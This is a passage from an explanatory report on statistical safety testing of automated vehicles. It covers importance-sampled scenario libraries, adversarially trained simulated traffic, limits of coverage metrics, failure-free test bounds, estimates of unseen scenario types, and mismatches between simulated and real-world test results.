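Here $W$ is the total criticality of the library, $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of scenarios outside it, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any vehicle, because every scenario could be selected.

They also prove that if the surrogate crashes exactly when the vehicle does, and the library contains all those crashes, one test is enough. With $\epsilon$ set to zero, every test then ends in a crash with a weight of $W$, so every test gives the same estimate. The tester already knows $W$, because it is the surrogate's crash rate, so even that one test is unnecessary. In practice, tests are needed to correct for the surrogate's errors.

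### Fifty-one tests instead of 96,300

The savings in the three published cases are enormous:

| Case | Failure | Margin of error | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Crash | 30% | 96,300 | 51 |
| Following a car for 30 s | Crash | 20% | 18.75 million | 50 |
| Leaving a motorway | Missed exit | 20% | 660,000 | 2,600 |

Car following needs a different search because the car ahead can have any of 31 accelerations each second, which gives $31^{30}$ possible sequences, too many to list. The researchers instead describe the situation at each second by the lead car's speed, the gap between the cars and the rate at which the gap changes. That gives 45,885 situations, of which about a tenth are dangerous for the surrogate. A reinforcement-learning program then works out how likely each acceleration in each situation is to lead to a crash.

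In one example, the lead car is 6 m ahead, driving at 38 m/s, and the gap is closing at 2 m/s. In this situation, the test traffic most often brakes at 3.4 m/s², although it could brake at 4 m/s². Harder braking is more dangerous, but real drivers do it less often.

The motorway exit has the smallest saving, a factor of about 255. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* attributes such differences mainly to how closely the surrogate resembles the vehicle.

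These comparisons are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for any vehicle's safety. Both crash studies tested a simulated vehicle model that combines adaptive speed control with emergency braking. The "ordinary traffic" was also simulated, using scenarios drawn from the same exposure figures as the library's. If those figures were wrong, both methods would give the same wrong crash rate.

The exposure figures also have a margin of error, which the 30% does not include. Needing 96,300 random tests for that precision implies that the model crashed in roughly 4 of every 10,000 cut-ins. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the recorded cut-ins would be of the kind in which it crashes. A count of that size is uncertain by about 15%, which is tolerable. For a vehicle a hundred times safer, however, the recordings would contain only about two cut-ins of the kind in which it crashes. More tests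 could not then make the crash rate precise, because two examples are too few to estimate how often such cut-ins occur. The library greatly reduces the driving that the test vehicle has to do, but it still depends on recording enough ordinary traffic.

### When the surrogate is wrong

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in most runs of the test. Suppose the vehicle in the example with 200 tests has a fault the surrogate doesn't share, which causes crashes in another 5 of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins. Its true crash rate is then 10 in 10,000. If the tester runs 100 ordinary cut-ins, there is a 95% chance that none ends in a crash, and the estimate stays at about 5 in 10,000, half the true rate. If one does, that test has a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 105 in 10,000.

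The errors cancel when averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment. But the tester runs it only once and will probably get 5. The tester has no warning of the error, because the margin of error is also calculated from the crashes that occurred. In the cut-in study, only two or three of the 51 tests would come from outside the library, too few to offer much protection against an unexpected weakness.

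The opposite mistake, filling the library with scenarios the vehicle handles easily, wastes tests but is less dangerous. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* addresses both mistakes by changing the library during testing. The researchers deliberately chose a poorly matched surrogate, then ran 50 initial tests, half of them from outside the library. From the results, they used a statistical method called Gaussian process regression to estimate how the vehicle differs from the surrogate in untested scenarios, and how uncertain each estimate is.

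This method normally assumes that results change smoothly from one scenario to the next, but 2 m of extra gap can turn a crash into a safe stop. The program therefore first estimates where the vehicle and surrogate differ, then by how much. It runs the scenario whose result should improve the estimate most, updates the library and repeats.

Estimating the crash rate to within a 20% margin would have taken 190,000 tests with random cut-ins and 2,090 with the fixed library. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* reports that the adaptive version took 121: the 50 initial tests, 50 to adjust the library and 21 to measure the crash rate. Over 100 repetitions, the adaptive version averaged almost the same number of tests and always needed fewer than the fixed library.

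*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of regression for adaptive speed control. It starts from a set of situations that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then tests a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The failures lie in a small region at the edge of the set, where random sampling would rarely find them. Running ten times as many tests made the result nearly ten times as precise with importance sampling, but only about three times as precise with random sampling. The study treats all starting situations as equally likely, so it estimates the share of them that are unsafe, not a crash rate in traffic.

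Both studies use very few parameters, so the result of one test helps predict the results of similar tests. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied overtaking manoeuvres that take more than 1,400 numbers to describe. They first tested an IDM car using a surrogate that drives more cautiously. The surrogate avoided some crashes that the car did not, so the test traffic left out those situations and the estimated crash rate stayed below the true rate.

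Combining three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious styles, produced estimates that agreed with those from ordinary simulated traffic for three different vehicles, but it reduced the number of tests only 27- to 36-fold. Adjusting the mixture to each vehicle increased the reduction to between 43- and 46-fold. The IDM car needed 123 million tests in ordinary traffic and still needed 2.78 million with the adjusted mixture, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a track.

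The library method suits policies trained in simulation particularly poorly. It assumes that vehicles share "generic features", such as keeping a safe distance, and its surrogates are simple models of how people follow other cars or change lanes. None of these models depends on traffic cones, so none would assign a high criticality to the roadworks without cones where PlanT 2.0 failed. The policy's developers can do better by using the policy itself as the surrogate.

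### Training the traffic to be difficult

A library of short scenarios cannot represent a whole drive, in which dozens of vehicles make decisions several times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues instead train the surrounding traffic. A neural network determines when one of the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous and with what probability. The rest of the time, these vehicles all drive as people do in recordings.

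The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every decision made in it:

$$\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do in situation $s_k$. If a driver would cut in with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.1, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.01. Decisions the network doesn't alter have a ratio of 1, so they don't change the weight. The network alters decisions only rarely because a product of thousands of altered ratios would vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

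Such a network is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. The vehicle in the main experiment crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 m, so nearly all the training data come from moments when no crash was possible. Dense reinforcement learning deletes those moments and joins up the dangerous ones, such as another driver running a red light, an example given by Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre. On a two-lane motorway, the method skipped 95.7% of the drives entirely and 99.8% of all time steps.

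The network is meant to cause crashes, but its reward is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one. The penalty grows with the crash's weight, which is large when the test traffic produces that crash too seldom compared with its real frequency. Avoiding large penalties therefore trains the network to make likely crashes common in the test, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

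The trained traffic caused a crash in about 1 of 300 drives, roughly 20,000 times the natural rate, and the weights corrected the estimate for this increase. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 91,000 drives on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. For 25 km trips, it took 1,800 drives instead of 1.7 million.

Feng, Sun and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic to check the results. The two methods agreed, within the margin of error, on the total crash rate, the types of crash and the speed differences at impact. However, a variant whose network learned only from the traffic it was producing at the time underestimated the crash rate. A trained network can therefore give a wrong answer even when the formula is right on average.

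They then used the method on a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two empty test tracks with computer-generated virtual traffic. The estimate reached a 30% margin after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on Mcity's urban track. Testing in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests. That is too many to run with a real car, so these two crash rates could not be checked against ordinary testing, as the simulated ones were.

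The method varies only moving objects and road geometry, two of the six scenario layers. Adding rain or darkness would require large amounts of data on how often they occur and how people drive in them.

### Getting the traffic model right

All these estimates also depend on how the traffic model treats rare behaviour. If drivers' deviations from their usual behaviour follow a normal distribution, a deviation of more than five standard deviations is about 110 times rarer than one of more than four. If the probability of exceeding a given deviation instead falls with the cube of its size, the larger deviation is only about twice as rare. The two models can produce similar everyday driving but very different crash rates.

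*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared a Gaussian model with a distribution that has more extreme deviations in large simulations. The Gaussian model significantly underestimated the crash rates of both human drivers and automated vehicles. The other distribution gave 3.1 crashes per million for human drivers and 1.3 for automated vehicles, neither significantly different from the real rates. Matching the overall rate is a useful check, but a model can do that and still produce the wrong mixture of crashes.

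*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) goes further by giving simulated drivers several kinds of human error and adjusting the probability of each until the types of crash occur about as often as in reality. To keep this manageable, it assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. That is reasonable if one mistake is enough to cause a crash. If a crash happens only when two drivers make the same kind of mistake, doubling the probability of that mistake would quadruple the number of such crashes.

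*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware, driving laps of Mcity in this traffic, crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the average human driver's rate per mile. Some crashes happened because Autoware had the right of way and kept going when another driver failed to yield. The testers did not know how the software works and had not designed a scenario to look for this fault.

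That gap is so large that Autoware would still be far worse than a human driver even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten. For a vehicle that seems 20% safer than human drivers, a much smaller error in the traffic model could reverse the conclusion.

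## When has a library tested enough?

Many scenario libraries don't include how often each scenario occurs in traffic, so testers can't calculate a crash rate and stop when its margin of error is small enough. They often rely on coverage instead, the share of some list of conditions that the tests have reached. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on how the conditions are divided up, and even 100% coverage doesn't give a failure rate.

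### Counting cells

The simplest measure divides each parameter into intervals, which together form a grid of cells, and counts the cells that contain at least one test. Take cut-ins with a gap of 0 to 60 m and a closing speed of 0 to 20 m/s. A tester divides them into cells of 10 m by 5 m/s and runs one test in the middle of each, 24 in all. The coverage of these 24 tests changes with the size of the cells:

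| Cell size | Cells | Cells with a test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m × 10 m/s | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 m × 5 m/s | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 5 m × 2.5 m/s | 96 | 24 | 25% |
| 2 m × 0.4 m/s | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% |

The last row uses the Michigan library's step sizes. The choice of step size is arbitrary, which Zhao and colleagues give as one reason coverage has limited credibility as a stopping rule.

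A cell is small enough if the policy behaves the same way throughout it, but the tester can't know that without running more tests. Suppose a cell covers gaps of 20 to 30 m and closing speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, and a policy reacts after 0.8 s and then brakes at 9 m/s². In the middle of the cell, at 25 m and 12.5 m/s, the policy needs 18.7 m to avoid a crash, so it stops in time. In the corner, at 20 m and 15 m/s, it needs 24.5 m and crashes, although a policy that reacted after 0.3 s would need only 17 m. The slower policy crashes in about 8% of the cell, but the cell still counts as covered.

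*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a minimum number of tests in each cell and at least one test at both ends of every interval. Those tests could still miss this crash, because the policy passes at 20 m and 12.5 m/s, narrowly passes at 25 m and 15 m/s, and fails only when the short gap and the high speed occur together. The study therefore also requires tests of combinations of two or three parameters.

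A single coverage percentage makes those combinations easy to overlook. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied five parameters in CARLA: the car's speed, the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist, their angle of approach, the distance and the moment they appear. They report 100% coverage from a little over 1,000 scenarios because every value of every parameter occurred in at least one scenario, which nine tests would have been enough to achieve.

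| What the tests have to include | How many there are | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 35 | 9 |
| Every pair of values | 485 | At least 72 |
| Every set of three values | 3,325 | At least 504 |
| Every full combination | 15,120 | 15,120 |

The two longest lists of values have nine and eight entries, which make 72 pairs, and each test can include only one pair. About 1,000 scenarios can cover at most 7% of the full combinations of values. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a more useful figure if they identified the right ones.

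### Attributes, conflicts and graphs

Many conditions, such as the type of road, have no natural scale to divide into cells. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in an operational design domain, which means someone has to decide which scenarios are essential.

The ODD Coverage Score in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* rates scenario generators on six equally weighted dimensions, including road types, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and differences in traffic regulations. Weather and lighting are not among the six. Each dimension is scored from 0.1 to 1, so a generator with the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists can still reach 85 out of 100.

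A checklist of events is more concrete. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict, such as losing traction and running off the left side of the road, from a large US study of human drivers. People label some recorded scenes, and a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more. A small network then learns to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed, so checking which conflicts a set of recordings lacks takes little computation. But like crash records, a list based on human driving can miss the kinds of mistake specific to a driving policy.

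*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides the number of scenario classes observed by the number its classifier can express. It also counts how often each class occurred. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a traffic scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and the links show who is following, driving beside or coming towards whom. The researchers described 18 common patterns this way and searched for them in about 17,000 recorded scenes from US cities and 2,050 scenes they had generated in CARLA.

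A cut-out at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. That is about six simulated scenes, enough to mark the pattern as covered on a checklist. Even when a pattern was common in both collections, the CARLA scenes containing it sometimes lacked whole ranges of speed. The 18 patterns had a node coverage of only 62%, which suggests that more than a third of the road users were in arrangements that none of the patterns describes.

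A coverage measurement can also be wrong because the simulator didn't produce what the tester asked for. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) study simulators that generate scenes with neural networks. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, such a simulator may produce a daytime scene containing only cars. They therefore count a condition as covered only if it occurred in a plausible scene that doesn't duplicate another. In their main experiment, the simulator fully carried out 304 of 360 requests, so counting requests would have overstated the evidence.

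### Why full coverage is not a failure rate

Coverage does not account for how often each kind of scenario occurs in traffic or how likely the policy is to fail in it. Zhao and colleagues combine the two in the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the policy fails in a scenario drawn at random from the traffic it will meet. It is calculated in the same way as a crash rate, except that the tester can count any kind of failure.

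Suppose a policy fails in 90% of the scenarios in one of the 24 cells and in none of the others. It has a 10% chance of passing all 24 tests. If that cell contains one in 10,000 of the cut-ins on real roads, the policy fails in 9 of every 100,000 cut-ins. If it contains one in ten, the policy fails in 9 of every 100. Coverage is 100% and the test results are identical in both cases, but the second failure rate is a thousand times the first.

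### Ten thousand passes

A tester who draws scenarios at random, as often as they occur in traffic, can do without cells. The earlier calculation for failure-free miles then works for scenarios too. Solved for the failure probability $p$, it gives a 95% upper limit after $n$ independent tests without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 passes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. If a car meets ten such scenarios a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about one failure a year.

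*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the distance version to emergency braking that activates for no reason. If the acceptable rate is $A$ per kilometre, the car has to drive about $3/A$ kilometres without a false activation. Allowing no failures keeps the test as short as possible, but it rejects many good systems. A system with half the acceptable rate has a 78% chance of at least one failure over that distance. The tester can't extend the drive after a failure, because extra attempts would raise a bad system's chance of passing above 5%.

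The tests also have to be independent. A policy that passes 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 passes but has been tested on only 100 scenarios, so the upper limit on its failure rate in traffic is about 3 in 100. If the simulator repeats each run exactly, the other 9,900 runs add no information.

As with failure-free miles, the count starts again if the policy changes. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so improving the response to cut-outs may worsen the response to cut-ins. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require a new test if the policy is modified after a failure. Reporting only the best result from several versions can also make a policy look much safer than it is. If 20 versions all have a failure rate of $3/n$ and each is run on its own set of $n$ tests, each has a 5% chance of no failures, but the chance that at least one has none is 64%.

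Moving to a different city changes how often each scenario occurs. If no scenario becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double, so 10,000 passes still support a limit of 6 in 10,000. But if the new city has trams and the old one had none, those passes set no limit on failures involving trams. Zhao and colleagues note that new roads and roadworks can also change the frequencies in the same city.

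For the same reason, 10,000 passes in a library of hard cases give no limit for ordinary traffic without the weights from importance sampling.

### Rare faults and common ones

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, and Zhao and colleagues think vehicle testers can reuse some of the results. In partition testing, engineers divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try some from each, usually to find faults. In random testing, they sample inputs at the frequencies expected in real use, usually to decide whether the program is ready for release. Scenario-based testing resembles partition testing, with logical scenarios as the groups, while driving many miles resembles random testing.

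Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A library that specialises in rare situations could therefore lead to many repairs that hardly improve the car's safety.

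This comparison treats all failures as equally serious. If the rare fault kills people and the common one scrapes a kerb, the rare one should come first. Even a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of driving would occur about 20 times a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use.

To compare the two methods, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much risk remains after testing and repair. Suppose that a policy has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction $q$ of ordinary scenarios. After $t$ random tests, the expected probability of failure is

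$$q\,(1-q)^t$$

because the fault survives only if every test misses it. With a library, the tester runs $t_i$ tests of each scenario type $i$, and each has a probability $d_i$ of revealing the fault. The expected probability of failure is then

$$q\,\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

If the fault can appear in every type of scenario, the library does better whenever its tests are more likely to reveal the fault than ordinary driving is. If the fault affects only one type, the result depends on how common that type is. The following example has 1,000 tests, which the library divides equally among 20 scenario types:

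| Where the policy fails | Random tests find the fault | Library finds the fault | Failures left per million scenarios, random tests | Failures left per million scenarios, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic | 10% | Over 99% | 90 | 0.5 |
| 1% of a type that makes up 50% of traffic | 99% | 40% | 33 | 3,000 |

The library is better at finding the first fault because it tests rare scenario types as often as common ones. It is much worse at finding the second because only 50 of its tests cover the type that makes up half of all traffic. With 20 types, the methods do about equally well when the faulty type makes up a twentieth of traffic.

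This shows that neither method always wins, but not how often each would win. The second kind of example assumes that the library's tests are no harder than ordinary scenarios of the same type, but people who build real libraries usually look for hard ones. The model also assumes that a repair removes the fault without creating another, which is doubtful for a retrained neural network.

Combining the methods seems sensible. With 500 random tests and 500 from the library, the chance of finding the fault is about 93% in the first case and 94% in the second.

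### How much is still unseen?

A library can't include a scenario type that nobody has thought of or recorded. However, the rate at which new types still turn up gives some idea of how many are missing. If $n$ recorded scenes contain $f_1$ types that occur exactly once, the chance that the next scene is of a new type is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits this result to Good and Turing. If one of the $n$ scenes is removed at random, the chance that its type no longer appears among the others is $f_1/n$, because $f_1$ scenes are the only ones of their type. A new scene has about the same chance of being of an unseen type. If 10,000 scenes include 40 types that occur once, that chance is about one in 250.

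Estimating the number of unseen types is harder. One method in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) is the Chao estimator, usually written as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of types that occur once and $f_2$ is the number that occur twice. If 40 types occur once and ten occur twice, at least 80 more are probably missing.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier et al., 2025) instead calculates how many scenes a collection needs before it probably contains every type above a given frequency. For 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 scenes for types that make up one scene in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. This is the $3/n$ rule again, because a type with frequency $p$ is missing from $n$ scenes with probability $(1-p)^n$.

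Whether a library has tested enough depends on how finely the types are divided. Roßberg and colleagues used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. With 64 categories, they needed 3,853 scenes to find every known category and any new one with a frequency of one in 1,000. With 128, they would have needed 29,986, because some of the finer categories were very rare. Their recordings were therefore sufficient for 64 categories but supplied only about a third of the scenes needed for 128, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose between the two divisions.

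Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided the wearers' activities very finely, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

Letting a network choose each scene's category can also hide new types of scene, because the network assigns every scene to the closest known category. For example, it may group a car swerving around a fallen ladder with ordinary lane changes.

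A long tail of rare types makes these estimates much less useful. Suppose 99% of scenes belong to familiar types, and the other 1% are spread evenly over a million rare types, so that each rare type has a frequency of one in 100 million. A collection of 10,000 scenes would contain about 100 from the tail, nearly all of different types. The first formula correctly gives a 1% chance that the next scene is of a new type. But after a million scenes, the chance would still be 0.99%. With 10,000 scenes, the second formula fails because probably no type would occur exactly twice, and the tester would have to divide by zero.

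Knowing that 1% of scenes will be new also doesn't show how the policy will handle them. If it fails in one in a hundred of these new scenes, they add one failure per 10,000 scenes overall. A developer who wants a failure rate below one in a million would have to show that the policy copes with nearly all the new types of scene, without having seen them.

The same difficulty affects the stopping rule in *WM-Cov*. A tester may stop when, over a recent run of tests, coverage has barely grown, hardly any new kinds of failure have appeared, and the margin of error on the failure rate is small. The tester chooses the length of that run and the limit for each measure. But a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of causing no failures in 1,000 tests, and there can be many such faults.

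### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera that works exactly as designed may still fail to recognise a trailer. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain, the standard divides scenarios into four areas:

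| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Roadworks without cones were in area 3 for PlanT 2.0 until Gerstenecker and colleagues tested them. The test moved them to area 2, and a successful repair would move them to area 1.

A tester can't list the scenarios in area 3, but can try to limit how often they cause harm. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the requirement as a "sufficiently low" likelihood of encountering further unknown, unsafe scenarios. ISO 21448 doesn't set one limit for every system. In its example for emergency braking, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer takes the collision rate from traffic statistics and can then use the $3/A$ rule to work out how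 far to drive.

Ordinary driving has an advantage over a library here because it includes unknown scenarios as often as they occur. A long enough drive without a failure puts an upper bound on the combined risk from known and unknown scenarios, provided the routes represent where customers will drive. ISO 21448 recommends long-term fleet testing and exploratory driving on real roads for this purpose. The 2022 edition still applies, although ISO began work on a draft of its successor in July 2026.

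Since such drives can be impractically long, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten them, including simulated driving and scenario-based testing. One option is to use ordinary traffic to estimate how often a dangerous situation arises, and tests of that situation alone to estimate how often the system fails in it. This saves a lot of driving, but only for situations that somebody has already identified. The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, but they found significant gaps or weaknesses in all ten methods and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

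## Do results in simulation hold on real roads?

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to real roads only if the policy passes and fails in roughly the same scenarios in both. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two kinds of mismatch. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the policy passes tests that it would fail on the road. One that is harder creates false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that don't exist outside the simulator.

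### Sensors, vehicle and traffic

A simulator can be wrong about what the policy observes, how the car responds to commands, and what other road users do. These errors can combine. On a dry road at 50 km/h, the policy that brakes for a stationary car at a TTC of 1.2 s stops with 1.8 m to spare in the simulator. If the real sensors make the car ahead appear 1.4 m too far away, the policy brakes 1.4 m later and stops with 0.4 m to spare. If the sensors are accurate but the real brakes decelerate the car at 8 m/s² instead of 9, the margin is also 0.4 m. With both errors, the policy hits the car at about 14 km/h, a collision that a tester would miss by checking the sensor model and the brake model separately.

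In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019) drove a real prototype car at 100 km/h while another car cut in from the left and braked. A satellite positioning system accurate to 1 cm recorded both cars' positions. The prototype's own sensors placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away throughout.

The researchers then reran the cut-in in simulation. Supplying the exact positions gave the driving software better information than it had on the road, which can change its behaviour. This made the test less faithful, so Wagner and colleagues recommend a sensor model that reproduces the real sensors' error.

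How much each error matters depends on what is being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, judge whether a simulator is adequate for a particular purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Most self-play policies intended for real cars receive exact positions in training, so errors in simulated images don't affect them. On the road, another program has to estimate those positions from sensor data, and the policy receives any errors in the estimates.

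### Traffic that ignores the car, and traffic that makes way

Log replay can penalise careful driving. Suppose a recorded driver passed a row of parked cars at 50 km/h, with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. A policy slows to 40 km/h in case a child runs out. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 2.8 m/s and hits the policy's car about seven seconds later. A real driver would have slowed down too. If the developer counts the collision as the policy's fault and trains the policy to avoid it, the policy learns to pass parked cars faster.

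Reactive traffic can hide dangerous driving, because IDM cars brake hard for a car that cuts in. If the policy pulls out 15 m ahead of an IDM car that is 10 m/s faster, the IDM car brakes at 9 m/s² and matches the policy's speed after closing only 5.6 m of the gap. A human driver who takes a second to react and then brakes just as hard has 5 m left when the braking starts, and hits the policy's car at a speed difference of about 11 km/h.

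The same IDM cars can be too aggressive at junctions. They respond only to a vehicle ahead in their own lane, so in one example from *nuPlan-R* a car approaching from the side takes priority as if the ego vehicle weren't there. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in the original nuPlan simulator, even when the cars do. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes that simulator, says this is because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

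*nuPlan-R* tested the same planners in IDM traffic and in its own learned traffic. The scores below, out of 100, are from a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
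| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human drive | Replayed | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Hybrid fell from first place among the planners to third, and PlanTF rose from fifth to second, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different one in each kind of traffic. The last row gives a good reason to distrust IDM traffic, because the human drivers' recorded paths score lower there than two rule-based planners.

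It is less clear whether the new ranking is right. The learned traffic behaves much more like the recordings, for example in how often vehicles come close to colliding. But only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react, while the rest replay the log. This favours planners that imitate the recorded drivers, and those are mostly the ones whose scores rose. The study compares its traffic with real traffic, but not the planners' scores with real drives.

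Scoring rules may account for part of the change. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some scoring rules measure how closely the car follows the human recording, and so penalise other reasonable ways of driving. It also cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced IDM traffic with a different learned model. They found that IDM traffic made planners look better than they were, by varying amounts, and that rankings shifted. In *nuPlan-R*, by contrast, most learned planners did better without IDM traffic. The two studies agree that traffic models affect rankings, but not on whether IDM traffic overstates or understates planners' performance.

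Learned traffic may also be less responsive than it looks. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated drivers by having them try several manoeuvres over a short predicted future. Earlier methods usually fix the other vehicles' movements at the start of that future, so a simulated driver can't learn how others would respond to its manoeuvre. *ForSim* updates those movements at every step, which made the resulting traffic safer.

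### From 1,294 simulations to 23 track runs

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early direct comparison of simulated and real tests using a full-sized car. The researchers ran the open-source driving software Apollo in a detailed digital copy of part of a Californian test site, then in a Lincoln on the site itself. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. Each version of the scenario specified when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre.

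The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations, of which about 2% were unsafe. They plotted the results and picked seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to the unsafe region, and two well inside a safe region. They left out a second group of unsafe cases because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

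| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, close to unsafe cases | 10 | 9 |
| Safe, well clear of them | 5 | 5 |

Of the track runs that simulation had predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 predicted to be safe (93.3%) were safe. The method worked well for finding faults. Simulation led the researchers to a real collision with the dummy after only a handful of track runs, which is useful because setting up the track takes eight people half a day.

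A simulator whose safe verdicts hold 93.3% of the time can still miss most dangerous cases. If one in 15 of this simulator's roughly 1,270 safe cases were really unsafe, it would have missed about 85 dangerous cases and found only 26. The number missed is probably lower, because two-thirds of the safe runs came from cases chosen for being close to the unsafe region. But with only 15 runs, the share of safe verdicts that hold could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%, even if all the runs were independent.

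Part of the mismatch between simulation and track results came from how the track tests were run. The platform could not start automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track. In another, distances ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five track runs.

To separate timing errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues reran four of the track runs in simulation, using the pedestrian timings they had measured. The largest gap between the car's simulated and real paths was still 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't fully model a slight slope. The researchers also suspect that sparser laser data in simulation and differences in the computers running Apollo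 contributed to the gap.

Four of the six unsafe track runs happened because Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and driving on. Such a planner is sensitive to small differences in timing, so even a very accurate simulator might not predict the result of a single run. It would be more useful to repeat each scenario many times in simulation and on the track and compare how often the car fails.

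### A model car in two rooms

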